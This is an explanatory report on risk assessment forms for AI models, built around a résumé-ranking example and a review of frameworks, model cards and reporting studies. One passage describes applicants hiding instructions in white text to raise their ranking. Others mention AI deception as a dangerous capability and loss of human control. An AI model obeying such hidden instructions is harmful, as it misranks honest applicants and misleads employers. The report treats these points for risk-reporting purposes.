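# Risk assessment forms for AI models: reporting ethical and social harms and the reliability of risk estimates

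## What a risk assessment form is and who uses it

A risk assessment form for an AI model is a document with fixed questions or headings, where an organisation states what harm the model could do, how likely and how bad that harm is, and what the organisation has done about it. Companies fill in these forms before they release or buy a model, and government departments do so before they automate a decision. In the European Union, the developers of the most advanced models now send a version to a regulator.

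The names for these documents vary. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of methods by a British research body, found neither a standard process nor a common vocabulary. Berrick (2024), in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, drew on talks with more than 60 companies and reported that some governments treat "risk assessment" and "impact assessment" as the same thing while others keep them apart. People who separate the terms use "impact" for good or bad effects and "risk" only for bad ones. This report uses "risk assessment form" for both kinds of document, since both contain an estimate of possible harm.

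Suppose a company releases a general-purpose language model, one that people can use for many tasks, including tasks its developer never planned. A software firm builds the model into a recruitment product that employers use to rank résumés. The developer still has to fill in a risk assessment form, even though it did not train the model for hiring and has no contact with applicants.

### How answers become a decision

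The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) contains a typical current form, written for public bodies that build, buy or use AI. A project team starts with questions in nine categories, including fairness, security and legal compliance. One of the fairness questions is whether the tool displays "bias toward certain groups". The team scores the likelihood and impact of every risk it finds, each from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two scores. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 5 percent, 3 means between 20 and 50 percent, and 5 means above 80 percent.

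In the résumé case, if the team thinks there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that the product ranks older applicants unfairly, the likelihood is 3. If the team rates the impact at 4, the risk scores 12 out of a possible 25. The team compares that score with the organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount of risk its senior leaders have decided to tolerate. If the score falls within the appetite, the team can accept the risk. If the score is too high, the team can drop the use, limit the risk (by having a recruiter read every résumé, say) or transfer some of the liability to a supplier, though a transfer does not help an applicant whom the product ranks unfairly.

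Multiplying the scores loses information. A catastrophic harm with a chance below 5 percent scores 5, and so does a negligible harm that is almost certain, though few people would handle them the same way. Reviewers therefore need the likelihood and the impact as well as their product. The scores also depend partly on judgement. The UK government acknowledges that AI projects lack historical data and tells teams to combine whatever records exist with model tests, trials and expert opinion. It wants teams to include lawyers, security staff and people who know the business alongside the engineers, and to repeat the assessment as the system changes.

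The consequences of the estimate depend on the form. The score on the Canadian government's questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, determines which safeguards a department must adopt. A company buying software may choose another supplier. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that identifying a risk does not ensure that anyone avoids it. Someone with the authority to delay a release or change a product has to read the form and act on it.

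### Risk, severity and uncertainty

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a definition of risk to AI that comes from risk science, the study of how to assess and communicate risk in fields from nuclear power to food safety. It defines risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity for something that people value. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*).

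The difference matters when nobody knows the probability well. Suppose two developers both estimate a 30 percent chance of unfair ranking, one after thousands of test rankings and the other after an afternoon's discussion. If they also agree on severity, the risk is the same under the Act's definition. Under the risk scientists' definition, the second developer has additional uncertainty to report, and an employer would do well to ask about it.

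It also matters whose risk is being assessed. The UK government defines a risk as a possible event that affects an organisation's objectives, although its risk categories include people's wellbeing and rights. A company could read such a definition as covering little beyond lawsuits and bad publicity. But a job applicant who loses an interview because of a model is harmed whether or not anyone sues.

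Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, including how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Wrongly rejecting a thousand applicants is more severe than wrongly rejecting one. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, such as a 30 percent chance that a given ranking places women below equally qualified men.

Evaluators often report one of these without the other. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan added 80 names that signalled Black men, Black women, white men or white women to real résumés. They had three language models rank equally qualified candidates against real job descriptions in nine occupations. With one of the models, GritLM, résumés with white names had an advantage of about 10 percent among the top-ranked candidates for accounting and auditing jobs. They also reported that white names came out significantly ahead in 85.1 percent of tests and Black names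 in 8.6 percent.

Looking back at this work, Wilson and colleagues point out that the 10 percent figure describes severity but not how much it varies, while the 85.1 percent figure gives a likelihood with no severity. A preference for white names could mean 30 white and 20 Black candidates in the top 50, or 50 white and no Black candidates, and an employer would want to know which. No recruiter took part in the experiment, so the figures describe the models' rankings and not what happens once a person reads the list.

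Risk scientists distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, which call for different responses. Random (aleatory or stochastic) uncertainty is variation between cases that more knowledge would not remove. For example, the model may rank men and women evenly for one vacancy and unevenly for the next, and more tests would only describe that variation more exactly. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more study could reduce. For example, the developer may not know whether employers let the ranking decide or have a recruiter check it, but it could ask them.

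Random uncertainty can change how a model is judged even when its average result stays the same. A common measure of unfairness in hiring is disparate impact, the selection rate of the least-selected group divided by that of the most-selected group. By convention, a value below 0.8 counts as discriminatory. Wilson and colleagues compare two cases with the same average of 0.85, which looks acceptable. In the case with the wider spread, the probability of a result below 0.8 is more than 60 percent higher. When the average is 0.75, a wider spread instead makes a discriminatory result less likely, because more results land above 0.8. An employer therefore needs the developer to report the spread as well as the average.

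The 0.8 threshold is itself a source of knowledge uncertainty, because it rests on legal precedent and tradition, and nobody has shown that it captures unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If a recruiter reviews every low-ranked résumé, the residual risk comes from the unfair rankings that the recruiter fails to correct. Readers learn little from a form that lists safeguards without estimating the residual risk, because safeguards can vary widely in how well they work.

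### Models and systems, developers and deployers

An employer always uses an AI model as part of a system, never on its own. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and proposed a way to distinguish models from systems for current AI. In their definition, a model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. EU legislators take a similar view in *Recital 97* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. They write that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

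In the recruitment product, the software firm's standing instructions to the model are part of the system, as is any database of job descriptions that the product consults. An instruction to favour unbroken employment could disadvantage parents who took time off, and the developer's tests of the model would not reveal this. If the firm instead trains the model further on records of past hires, it changes the model's parameters and therefore, by Sun and colleagues' definition, the model itself. The developer's risk estimate then describes a model that the employer is no longer using.

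Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the boundary between a model and the application built on it. Sun and colleagues describe AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the application's own components had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Those remedies applied to the service, while the data may have remained embedded in the model. A form that covers only the model or only the application can miss a harm whose cause or remedy lies in the other.

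A developer is an organisation that builds a model, and a deployer is one that puts it to a particular use. EU law calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers companies that sell a system under their own name. Its term for a company that builds a model into a system is "downstream provider". So the recruitment software firm is a downstream provider and the employer is a deployer. One company can have several of these roles, as when a developer uses its own model to rank its job applicants.

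A developer should report on uses it does not control mainly because nobody else knows what data it trained the model on, which tests it ran and how the model failed them. Many of the companies behind Berrick's findings had trouble getting this information from outside developers for their own assessments. EU legislators similarly write in the European Commission's *Recital 101* that companies that build on a general-purpose model need to understand it well, both to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. Reporting by the developer also saves duplicated work. If a model has learned to rate applicants with certain names lower, the fault can appear in every recruitment product built on it, and it makes little sense for each employer to discover it separately.

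A developer can foresee much of what people will do with a general-purpose model but not all of it, which is why many of the companies Berrick describes found it hard to anticipate every risk. The AI Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use outside a system's intended purpose that predictable human behaviour may bring about. Ranking résumés need not be misuse, but it is an easy use to predict for a model that reads and compares documents. A developer can test for it without knowing which employers will do it. The developer cannot supply local details, such as who applies, how many people the employer rejects and whether a recruiter reads the list, so the deployer has to add them on a form of its own.

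### The main kinds of form

Four kinds of document do most of this work. They overlap, and companies do not always use these names for them.

| Kind of form | Purpose | Who fills it in | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Describe a model's intended uses and its measured performance, including for different groups | The developer | Engineers, buyers, policymakers, affected people |
| Risk profile | Summarise a system's risks and safeguards before purchase or deployment | An independent assessor or the developer | Procurement staff, regulators |
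| Impact assessment questionnaire | Rate a planned use and decide what safeguards it needs | The organisation planning the use | Managers, oversight bodies, sometimes the public |
| Frontier model report | Set out the gravest risks of a highly capable model and the measures against them | The developer | A regulator |

The model card is the oldest of the four. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page record with nine sections, including basic details, intended use, test results, ethical considerations and caveats. They asked developers to break down test results by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and race together, and to list unsuitable uses of the model. They expected the readers to include people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. However, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*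 (2024) records a concern that this kind of documentation suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

Sherman and Eisenberg (2023), in *AI Risk Profiles*, had a different complaint. A model card is built around intended uses, and with a multi-purpose model many of the worrying uses are ones the developer expects but does not intend. Ranking résumés with a general-purpose model may be one of them. Sherman and Eisenberg, who worked at the company Credo AI, proposed a template that starts from risk. It opens with an introduction to the system and its intended uses, then analyses risks and mitigations, reports evaluations and lists the laws and standards the system meets. The risk analysis has nine fixed categories:

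- abuse and misuse
- compliance
- environmental and societal impact
- explainability and transparency
- fairness and bias
- long-term and existential risk
- performance and robustness
- privacy
- security

Sherman and Eisenberg tried the template on five products, including Anthropic's Claude and GitHub Copilot, using only public information. Each profile had a summary table showing which of the nine risks applied and whether the developer had taken measures against them. They acknowledged that a yes or no in this table gives a remote risk the same weight as an immediate one. But they thought numerical scores would reflect the assessor's biases without data on actual harm. They also cautioned readers not to mistake reducing a risk for eliminating it.

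Their trial raised the question of who should fill in the form. An outsider has less reason to leave out embarrassing facts, but the developer knows more about how its system can fail and has unpublished test results. Sherman and Eisenberg saw advantages in both arrangements. In the résumé case, an outsider would probably lack facts about training data and unpublished tests and could not guess them, so the form would be hard to complete without the developer.

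Frontier model reports have a much smaller audience. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, give the EU's AI Office a report on how they identified, analysed and mitigated the most serious risks before they put a model on the market. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of that part of the code said they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. An employer choosing recruitment software is therefore more likely to use a model card or whatever information the software firm passes on.

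These forms appeared within a few years of one another. Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards at a conference in January 2019. Canada's questionnaire became compulsory for federal agencies that April, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). Model reports under laws and codes date from 2025. The AI Office published the final Code of Practice on 10 July, according to *EU AI Act* (Latham & Watkins, 2025), and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

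An employer who receives the developer's form for the language model has to decide how far to rely on it. To do so, the employer needs to know whether the developer named the harms applicants could suffer, which factors raised or lowered the estimate, how wrong the estimate could be, and how an error would affect the people being ranked. If a question is blank, the employer also needs to know whether the developer had nothing to report, did not know the answer, or preferred not to answer.

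## Which harms developers should report, and which they do

If a form tells developers to report "risks" without specifying risks to whom, developers have to decide whose losses to count. For example, if a model ranks résumés badly, the applicant who never hears back probably loses most. But the employer also misses a good candidate, the software firm may lose customers, and a whole group of workers may struggle to find jobs if enough employers use the same model.

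### Harms sorted by who bears them

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) sorts reportable harms by who suffers them. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was preparing a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. They recommend reporting harm to the developer itself, such as a damaged reputation, low staff morale or legal costs, mainly inside the organisation, and harm to anyone else both inside and outside it. The table lists their four groups, with entries that a developer could plausibly make for résumé ranking.

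| Who bears the harm | What the developer reports | Possible entry for résumé ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Effects on health, safety, well-being or fundamental rights | An applicant loses an interview because of her name |
| Groups | Effects on groups, especially those likely to suffer more than others | Parents with career gaps rank lower for most vacancies |
| Other organisations | Effects on organisations other than the developer | An employer misses qualified people and faces a discrimination claim |
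| Society | Damage to critical infrastructure, economic and national security, democratic institutions, quality of life or the environment | Employment falls in one part of the population; data centres use more electricity |

The developer would still have to test whether its model does any of this. One unfair ranking can appear in several rows, so adding up the rows would count it more than once. The group row is useful because some harms are hard to see one person at a time. If a model moves every woman down two places on a list of 200, hardly any woman could show that she lost an interview because of it, though women as a group would get fewer interviews.

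A firm that sells only recruitment software can reasonably write in the society row that it expects no damage to infrastructure, but the developer of the underlying model cannot, because a power company may be using the same model to help run its control room.

Barrett and colleagues suggest questions about effects on rights, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Several apply to hiring: how biased data or unfair decisions could affect equal treatment, how a system could expose personal information, and how it could affect people's right to decent work. The question about work was written mostly with machines that replace people in mind, but a model that keeps someone from getting hired affects the same right. Barrett and colleagues also want organisations to give people a way to complain and obtain a remedy, but this is of little use to applicants who never learn that a model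 ranked them.

Developers can also sort harms by kind. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a large expert survey, uses ten areas of harm: injury to people; damage to infrastructure, property or the environment; loss of money; toxic or malicious content; unequal treatment; and violations of rights, privacy or democratic norms.

Such a list works well as a cross-check, because a developer can fill in all four rows of the table and still forget privacy. Privacy matters when the model reads résumés, which may contain addresses, dates of birth and employment gaps that could suggest an illness.

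### How severe each harm is

Barrett and colleagues rate severity on a five-step scale that they took almost unchanged from NIST's guidance on risks to computer systems.

| Level | Effect | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible | No harm worth noting |
| Low | Limited | Minor harm to people, minor financial loss |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant harm to people, short of death or life-threatening injury |
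| High | Severe or catastrophic | Death, life-threatening injury, major financial loss, or an organisation that can no longer do one of its main jobs |
| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects | More than one of the above |

An applicant who misses one interview has suffered low or perhaps moderate harm on this scale. It is less clear how to rate the harm when ten thousand applicants do, because the descriptions of harm to people cover how badly someone is hurt, not how many people are. Barrett and colleagues partly address this by listing factors that can raise a harm's rating to "high". These include bias that affects a large share of a population in the same way, and a badly chosen goal, as when a developer trains a model to predict whom recruiters hired in the past and employers treat its output as a prediction of who would do the job well.

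An employer with forty vacancies could rate unfair ranking as moderate, while the developer, whose model sorts applicants for much of the labour market, rates it as high. Both would be correct because they are rating different amounts of harm, so each needs to state on the form which uses the rating covers.

The names of the severity levels can also be confusing. Barrett and colleagues thought that "serious" and "significant" put the moderate level too close to the high one, and they recommended that NIST change the wording. "Catastrophic" is a bigger problem because its meaning varies so much between scales. On their scale, it can describe an event that kills one person. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also used five levels in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but they defined a catastrophe as something like more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses,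 and rated 1 to 99 casualties as only "substantial". A buyer who compares two developers' forms needs to see the definitions as well as the ratings.

### What counts as reportable

Barrett and colleagues ask developers to report the harms they can reasonably foresee, which they interpret broadly to include misuse. By misuse they mean harmful use, deliberate or accidental, by an attacker or an ordinary customer. The form should therefore cover both an applicant who hides instructions to the model in white text on a white page and a recruiter who, with no bad intent, uploads résumés in a language the model reads poorly.

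It also includes uses that the developer never planned. Teams can find these by brainstorming, reading about similar systems and looking at what competitors' customers do. Barrett and colleagues want security staff to help look for misuse, and suggest that marketing and sales staff help spot other uses. A salesperson may well know, for example, that customers are asking for help with job applications. If people are likely to use a model for something more sensitive than its intended purpose, the developer may have to raise its overall risk estimate, even if the intended purpose looks harmless.

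A use can be foreseeable even if the developer bans it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes a comparison with cars, whose manufacturers have to allow for failures from "ordinary abuse" by drivers, even abuse that the contract or the law prohibits. By the same reasoning, a developer whose terms of service forbid automated hiring decisions should still report what happens when employers use its model to make them.

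Barrett and colleagues tell developers to report a harm even when they have no probability for it, especially if the harm could be severe. The entry may say only that the possible risk needs more research. An employer who reads that nobody has tested the model on applicants with disabilities knows to test it or ask someone who can. Without that entry, the employer may assume that the tests went well.

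The same applies to rare and extreme events, including what Barrett and colleagues call "Black Swan" events, which fall outside past experience. Their argument appeals partly to developers' self-interest, since a developer whose model causes a disaster will also lose sales and reputation, and will probably face large legal costs. They also advise developers of powerful or general-purpose models to look more than a year ahead, to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and to decide in advance which events would trigger an early review, such as a safeguard failing or much more powerful AI arriving sooner than expected.

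Such a form could become too long to be useful. If a developer lists every conceivable misuse of a language model, an employer will have to read pages about bioweapons and phishing before reaching the entry on applicants' names. Barrett and colleagues let organisations use a quick screening to decide which systems need a full assessment, but a general-purpose model would hardly ever pass as low-risk. Ordering the entries by severity and by use would help more, since an employer could then turn straight to those on hiring.

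Some details should stay off the public form. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers describe misuse in general terms and omit any non-obvious details that would help an attacker. In the résumé case, the developer could report that hidden text sometimes raises an applicant's rank, how often it did so in tests and which safeguards reduce it, without printing the wording that worked. This would tell employers what they need to know while giving dishonest applicants little help. The recommendation gives developers an excuse to withhold embarrassing results, but the excuse covers only the method of attack. It is hard to see how reporting that a model treats older applicants unfairly would help anyone attack it.

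### A form for long-tail harms

Ordinary risk assessment forms are poorly suited to harms that are very unlikely but very large. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls these tail risks. The most extreme are existential risks, or x-risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The paper introduces a questionnaire about x-risks, the x-risk sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own AI safety papers.

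Hendrycks and Mazeika use "nines" of reliability to explain why small probabilities matter for existential risk. A system that works with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so one that works 90 percent of the time has one nine and one that works 99.99 percent of the time has four. Each extra nine divides the chance of failure by ten. With most products, people eventually accept the remaining risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that every further nine is worth having when the risk is an existential catastrophe, because such a catastrophe could happen only once. If such catastrophes struck at random at a constant rate, one more nine would make civilisation last ten times as long on average.

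A typical form would not show the improvement. On the UK government's five-point scale, any chance below 5 percent gets a likelihood score of 1. A developer that cut the chance of a disaster from 4 percent to 0.004 percent would gain three nines but report the same score.

The x-risk sheet has fifteen questions, seven with written answers and eight with boxes to tick. Researchers first describe how their work should reduce existential risk, which hazards it affects directly, and which background conditions it improves, such as safety culture or monitoring. They then describe a future situation in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. The boxes cover reasons for doubt, for example that the results depend on strong assumptions or delicate settings, that the method needs people to be reliable, or that companies under competitive pressure would have a reason to drop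 it.

The rest of the sheet mostly concerns side effects. Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, and a more capable model may be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to name a way their own work could bring a catastrophe closer. They added this question to make researchers look for weaknesses in their own case. In the last question, researchers can list any remaining uncertainties.

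The sheet would need changes before a company could use it for a model. Its first question is how the work reduces risk, which suits a safety paper but would invite advertising on a product form. It also has no place for a probability or a severity level, but the question about making things worse would transfer well. A developer could describe the most plausible way its model might contribute to a mass-casualty event and say what evidence would change its mind. That answer belongs on the form for the underlying model, and the recruitment software firm need not provide one.

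### What model cards contain

Few developers report anything close to this. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models. They found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics in 64,116 of them, or 14 percent.

That figure overstates how many developers described risks. In 52,983 of those cards, the developer had left in place the template's standard text, which asks for a description of the risks. Others pointed to another card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2 percent of the whole collection, named any risk. Of the risk sections, 96 percent were exact duplicates of others. Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the individual risks, then merged similar ones by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks from 2,672 cards.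 On a sample of 50 cards, GPT-4o's extractions agreed with those of human readers 90 percent of the time.

The share of model cards with a section on risks had not risen since 2022, when it was 17 percent in a smaller set of cards. Rao and colleagues suspect that more developers now adapt an existing model and reuse its card.

Some entries are much more useful than others. An employer can do nothing with the entry "Makes mistakes". Another developer warned of trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), or roughly a hundred words of English. From that, an employer would know that the model could not handle a whole résumé.

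Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' entries with 967 risks that researchers had described and with 869 incidents in a public database built mainly from news reports. Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44 percent of their entries) and technical failures (37 percent). Both were real problems, making up 27 and 24 percent of the incidents respectively.

| Kind of harm | Developers' entries | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
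|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The largest gap between the harms developers report and those seen in incidents concerns malicious use. In one case, swindlers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. A developer testing a video model sees blurred hands and odd faces, but has to make a deliberate effort to imagine someone using the model for fraud. One developer wrote that a model "outputs realistic faces", which is true and relevant but does not state the harm.

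These percentages should be read with care. Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risk, including duplicates, so a card copied many times counts far more than a unique one. Many models on Hugging Face are also small and specialised, and the developer of a program that sorts film reviews has no reason to discuss deepfakes. The incident figures are also biased, because journalists report fraud more readily than a slow decline in working conditions. Rao and colleagues therefore do not think that researchers worry too much about social and economic harm. The low share of incidents may only mean that such harm takes years to appear and is hard to trace to a model.

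### What experts expect

Past incidents are a poor guide to harms that have not happened yet, so there is reason to ask experts. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings and reasons, read everyone else's, and may then change their own. Over three rounds, the experts considered 24 risks and divided their probability for each among the five levels of severity over the next five years.

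If governments and companies simply carried on as they were, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The experts then assumed that everyone took practical, affordable precautions. Five risks still stood above 10 percent:

- dangerous capabilities
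- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power

Developers on Hugging Face had hardly mentioned most of these harms. Social, economic and environmental harms together made up less than 2 percent of their entries.

The experts' percentages refer to all AI in the world, so a developer should not copy them onto the form for a particular model. Saeri and colleagues also describe them as averages of belief, not as frequencies that anyone has checked against events. Two experts who gave the same number may have had different disasters in mind, because either a million deaths or a worldwide loss of $100 billion over five years would count as catastrophic, and the loss is far easier to imagine. The survey is more useful for deciding which headings a form should have. A form for a general-purpose model with no heading for cyberattacks or unemployment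 leaves out harms that a large panel of experts considers both likely enough and bad enough to plan for.

The experts also rated who was most exposed to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it. MIT defines responsibility by whether someone ought to act, has the skills and resources to do so, and helps cause the harm. The experts considered users and the public the most exposed, and gave the most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models. So the organisation filling in the form will usually suffer little of the harm it describes.

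### What larger developers report

Hugging Face is full of hobby projects, so one might expect better from the companies behind well-known models. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers had published when they released a model, and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the reporting on seven topics:

- bias
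- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A report scored 0 if it contained nothing on a topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results without enough explanation, and 3 for results that a reader could properly understand.

Developers averaged 0.72, which is less than a vague mention, while outside evaluators averaged 2.62. The comparison probably favors the outside evaluators, because a developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out, whereas the outsiders' average seems to cover only the topics that each of them chose to study. Reuel and colleagues also limited their search for outside papers to peer-reviewed work. It would be fairer to say that outside evaluators explain their tests well and that developers often publish no tests.

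Reporting on some topics has declined. Meta published detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but only vague remarks for Llama 4. Across all developers, the average score for reporting on environmental costs was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later. The quarterly figures fluctuate, and some of the early ones cover only a few models, but the drop in environmental reporting is too large to be explained by that.

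Reuel and colleagues interviewed people at several developers to find out why. One said that companies avoided the topic of the environment because it had become "a touchy subject". Another said that their company played down its work on bias because of the political climate, and that companies often ran such tests only when they helped to sell the product, affected business figures or were legally required. Some gave practical reasons, saying that good methods for assessing privacy and labelling work hardly exist and take a long time to design.

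Outsiders can fill some of these gaps, for example by testing whether a model prefers certain names, as Wilson and Caliskan did with résumés. But they cannot learn from the model how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, or for what pay. Only 12 percent of developers' reports included anything about that work, and outsiders had published almost nothing on it. Outsiders also concentrate on famous models, so an employer whose software runs on an obscure one may find no independent tests of it.

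Some developers work with government institutes to test for dangers such as biological weapons. Reuel and colleagues left out these tests, so their scores don't measure how well companies report the gravest risks. A company could report those risks thoroughly and still give an employer almost no information about discrimination.

### Whether a better form helps

Some developers are willing to report more but do not know what to write. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that drafts the risk report for them. The tool looks up risks in the model cards of similar models and in a database of 649 real incidents. A language model then adapts these risks to the new model, matches them to particular uses and suggests safeguards.

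In the first RiskRAG experiment, 50 software developers judged a language model for use in hiring, either to filter résumés or to rank candidates before interviews. Each wrote an email asking a manager to approve the model and explaining its risks. The developers saw an ordinary model card for one model and a RiskRAG report for another, then rated both from 1 to 5. They rated the RiskRAG report higher for the range of risks it covered (4.46 against 3.40) and for clear advice on reducing them (4.08 against 3.08). Overall, 74 percent preferred the RiskRAG report. The differences in how easy the risks were to understand and how relevant they were to hiring were small enough to be due to chance. All the participants were men under 40 living in the United States, which is a narrow group to ask about discrimination in hiring.

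Preferring a report is weak evidence that it leads to better decisions. The next experiment tested decisions more directly. In it, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for captioning photographs or subtitling speech. They explained their choice, read about a real incident, read a risk report, and chose again. Developers and designers explained their choices better and named more risks after a RiskRAG report than after a model card. Media professionals also improved, but not significantly in statistical terms.

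Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice of model after reading the RiskRAG report. Rao and colleagues link this to the more careful reasoning they saw in people's answers. That may be right, but confidence also fell among people who read the ordinary card, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. Everyone had also just read about an AI system that had gone badly wrong, which could have lowered their confidence. And because Rao and colleagues had deliberately picked models of similar quality, there was no correct choice. The experiments support the claim that people reason better with a structured report, but nobody has yet shown that fewer people come to harm as a result.

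The tool ranks a risk higher if it affects many uses or has already caused a recorded incident. This sensibly puts common problems first, but a harm that has never happened will rank near the bottom of the list or not appear at all. A developer who relied on the tool alone would miss the rare harms that Barrett and colleagues' work and the x-risk sheet are meant to catch.

### Who can judge social harm

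Some critics doubt that even willing developers could complete such a form properly. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that harm comes from the way a model, an organisation and the people around them interact, so nobody can find it by examining the model alone. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, when a levee broke and nearly 1,400 people died. The authorities later spent $14.5 billion on flood defences, but the deaths were partly due to run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which better flood defences do not fix.

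The same argument applies to hiring. The developer doesn't know whether recruiters read past the first twenty names, whether applicants can appeal or whether other employers nearby use the same software, and all of these affect how much an unfair ranking hurts people. The essay adds that companies are not independent and do not represent the people their products affect. Drawing on the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, it also warns that a company's routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants.

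If that is right, developers will write boilerplate. A company that does not know who will use its model can write "may contain bias" and nothing more. The 52,983 untouched templates on Hugging Face suggest that many developers do not write even that.

Ignorance of context explains only some of the gaps, though. A developer can report how much electricity it used in training, or whom it paid to label data, without knowing anything about employers. Yet Reuel and colleagues found that these were among the least reported topics, and environmental reporting was much better a few years ago. The interviews suggest that embarrassment and commercial incentives matter at least as much as lack of knowledge. The boilerplate on Hugging Face comes from cards that hardly anyone checks, so it is poor evidence of what developers would write for a regulator, or for a large customer who can refuse to buy.

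The more constructive answer is to divide the work so that each party reports what it can find out itself. Reuel and colleagues separate tests of the model from studies of its effects on people and society, and accept that developers often lack the knowledge to do such studies. The developer can check whether changing the name on a résumé changes its rank. The software firm can repeat the test with its own instructions added. The employer can record who applied, whom it rejected and how often a recruiter overruled the ranking.

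The Knight essay recommends much the same for deployers, who would assess the particular use they plan rather than every risk that AI might pose. It also recommends involving outside experts. Its main example is sexual images made or shared without consent. A developer can block such images, but organisations that work with victims are better at recognising them and have more right to say what counts as abuse. In hiring, an employment lawyer or an organisation of disabled workers could play a similar role.

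Barrett and colleagues wanted NIST to write guidance on how developers and the companies that build on their models should share the work, partly because the information that developers pass on may not suit a particular application. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describe the "finger-pointing" that can follow when nobody has agreed who does what. Developers may have no data on how people use their models, and the companies that do have it may be unable to share it because of privacy rules or competition.

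Some harms would also be missing from every form because no single company could see them. Suppose forty employers use products built on the same model, and all forty reject the same woman for the same bad reason. Each employer has one rejection on file and sees nothing unusual. The developer's tests may have shown a slight preference that looked harmless. Only someone who combined the forty records would see that the model had shut her out of her profession. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that deployers may be best placed to collect such information and developers to combine and publish it. That could work if the developer runs the model on its own servers, but a developer that has released its model for anyone to download may not know which employers to ask.

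## Which factors drive the risk estimate

After listing the harms its model could cause, a developer has to estimate how large each risk is. Two developers could give identical answers about a model and still report different levels of risk if they use different rules to turn those answers into an estimate.

The rule used to estimate risk determines which facts about a model can change the estimate. Canadian government departments add up points. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases AI models, multiplies ratings. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, break a harmful event into steps, ask experts about each step and simulate the result.

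### Adding points

Departments answer 65 questions about risk in six areas on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire. Riskier answers add more points, and the total, called the raw impact score, can reach 169.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what departments report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, security classification |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income; how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them |
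| Project | 10 | 22 | Effects on disadvantaged groups, risk that people exploit the system |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision the system makes or supports |

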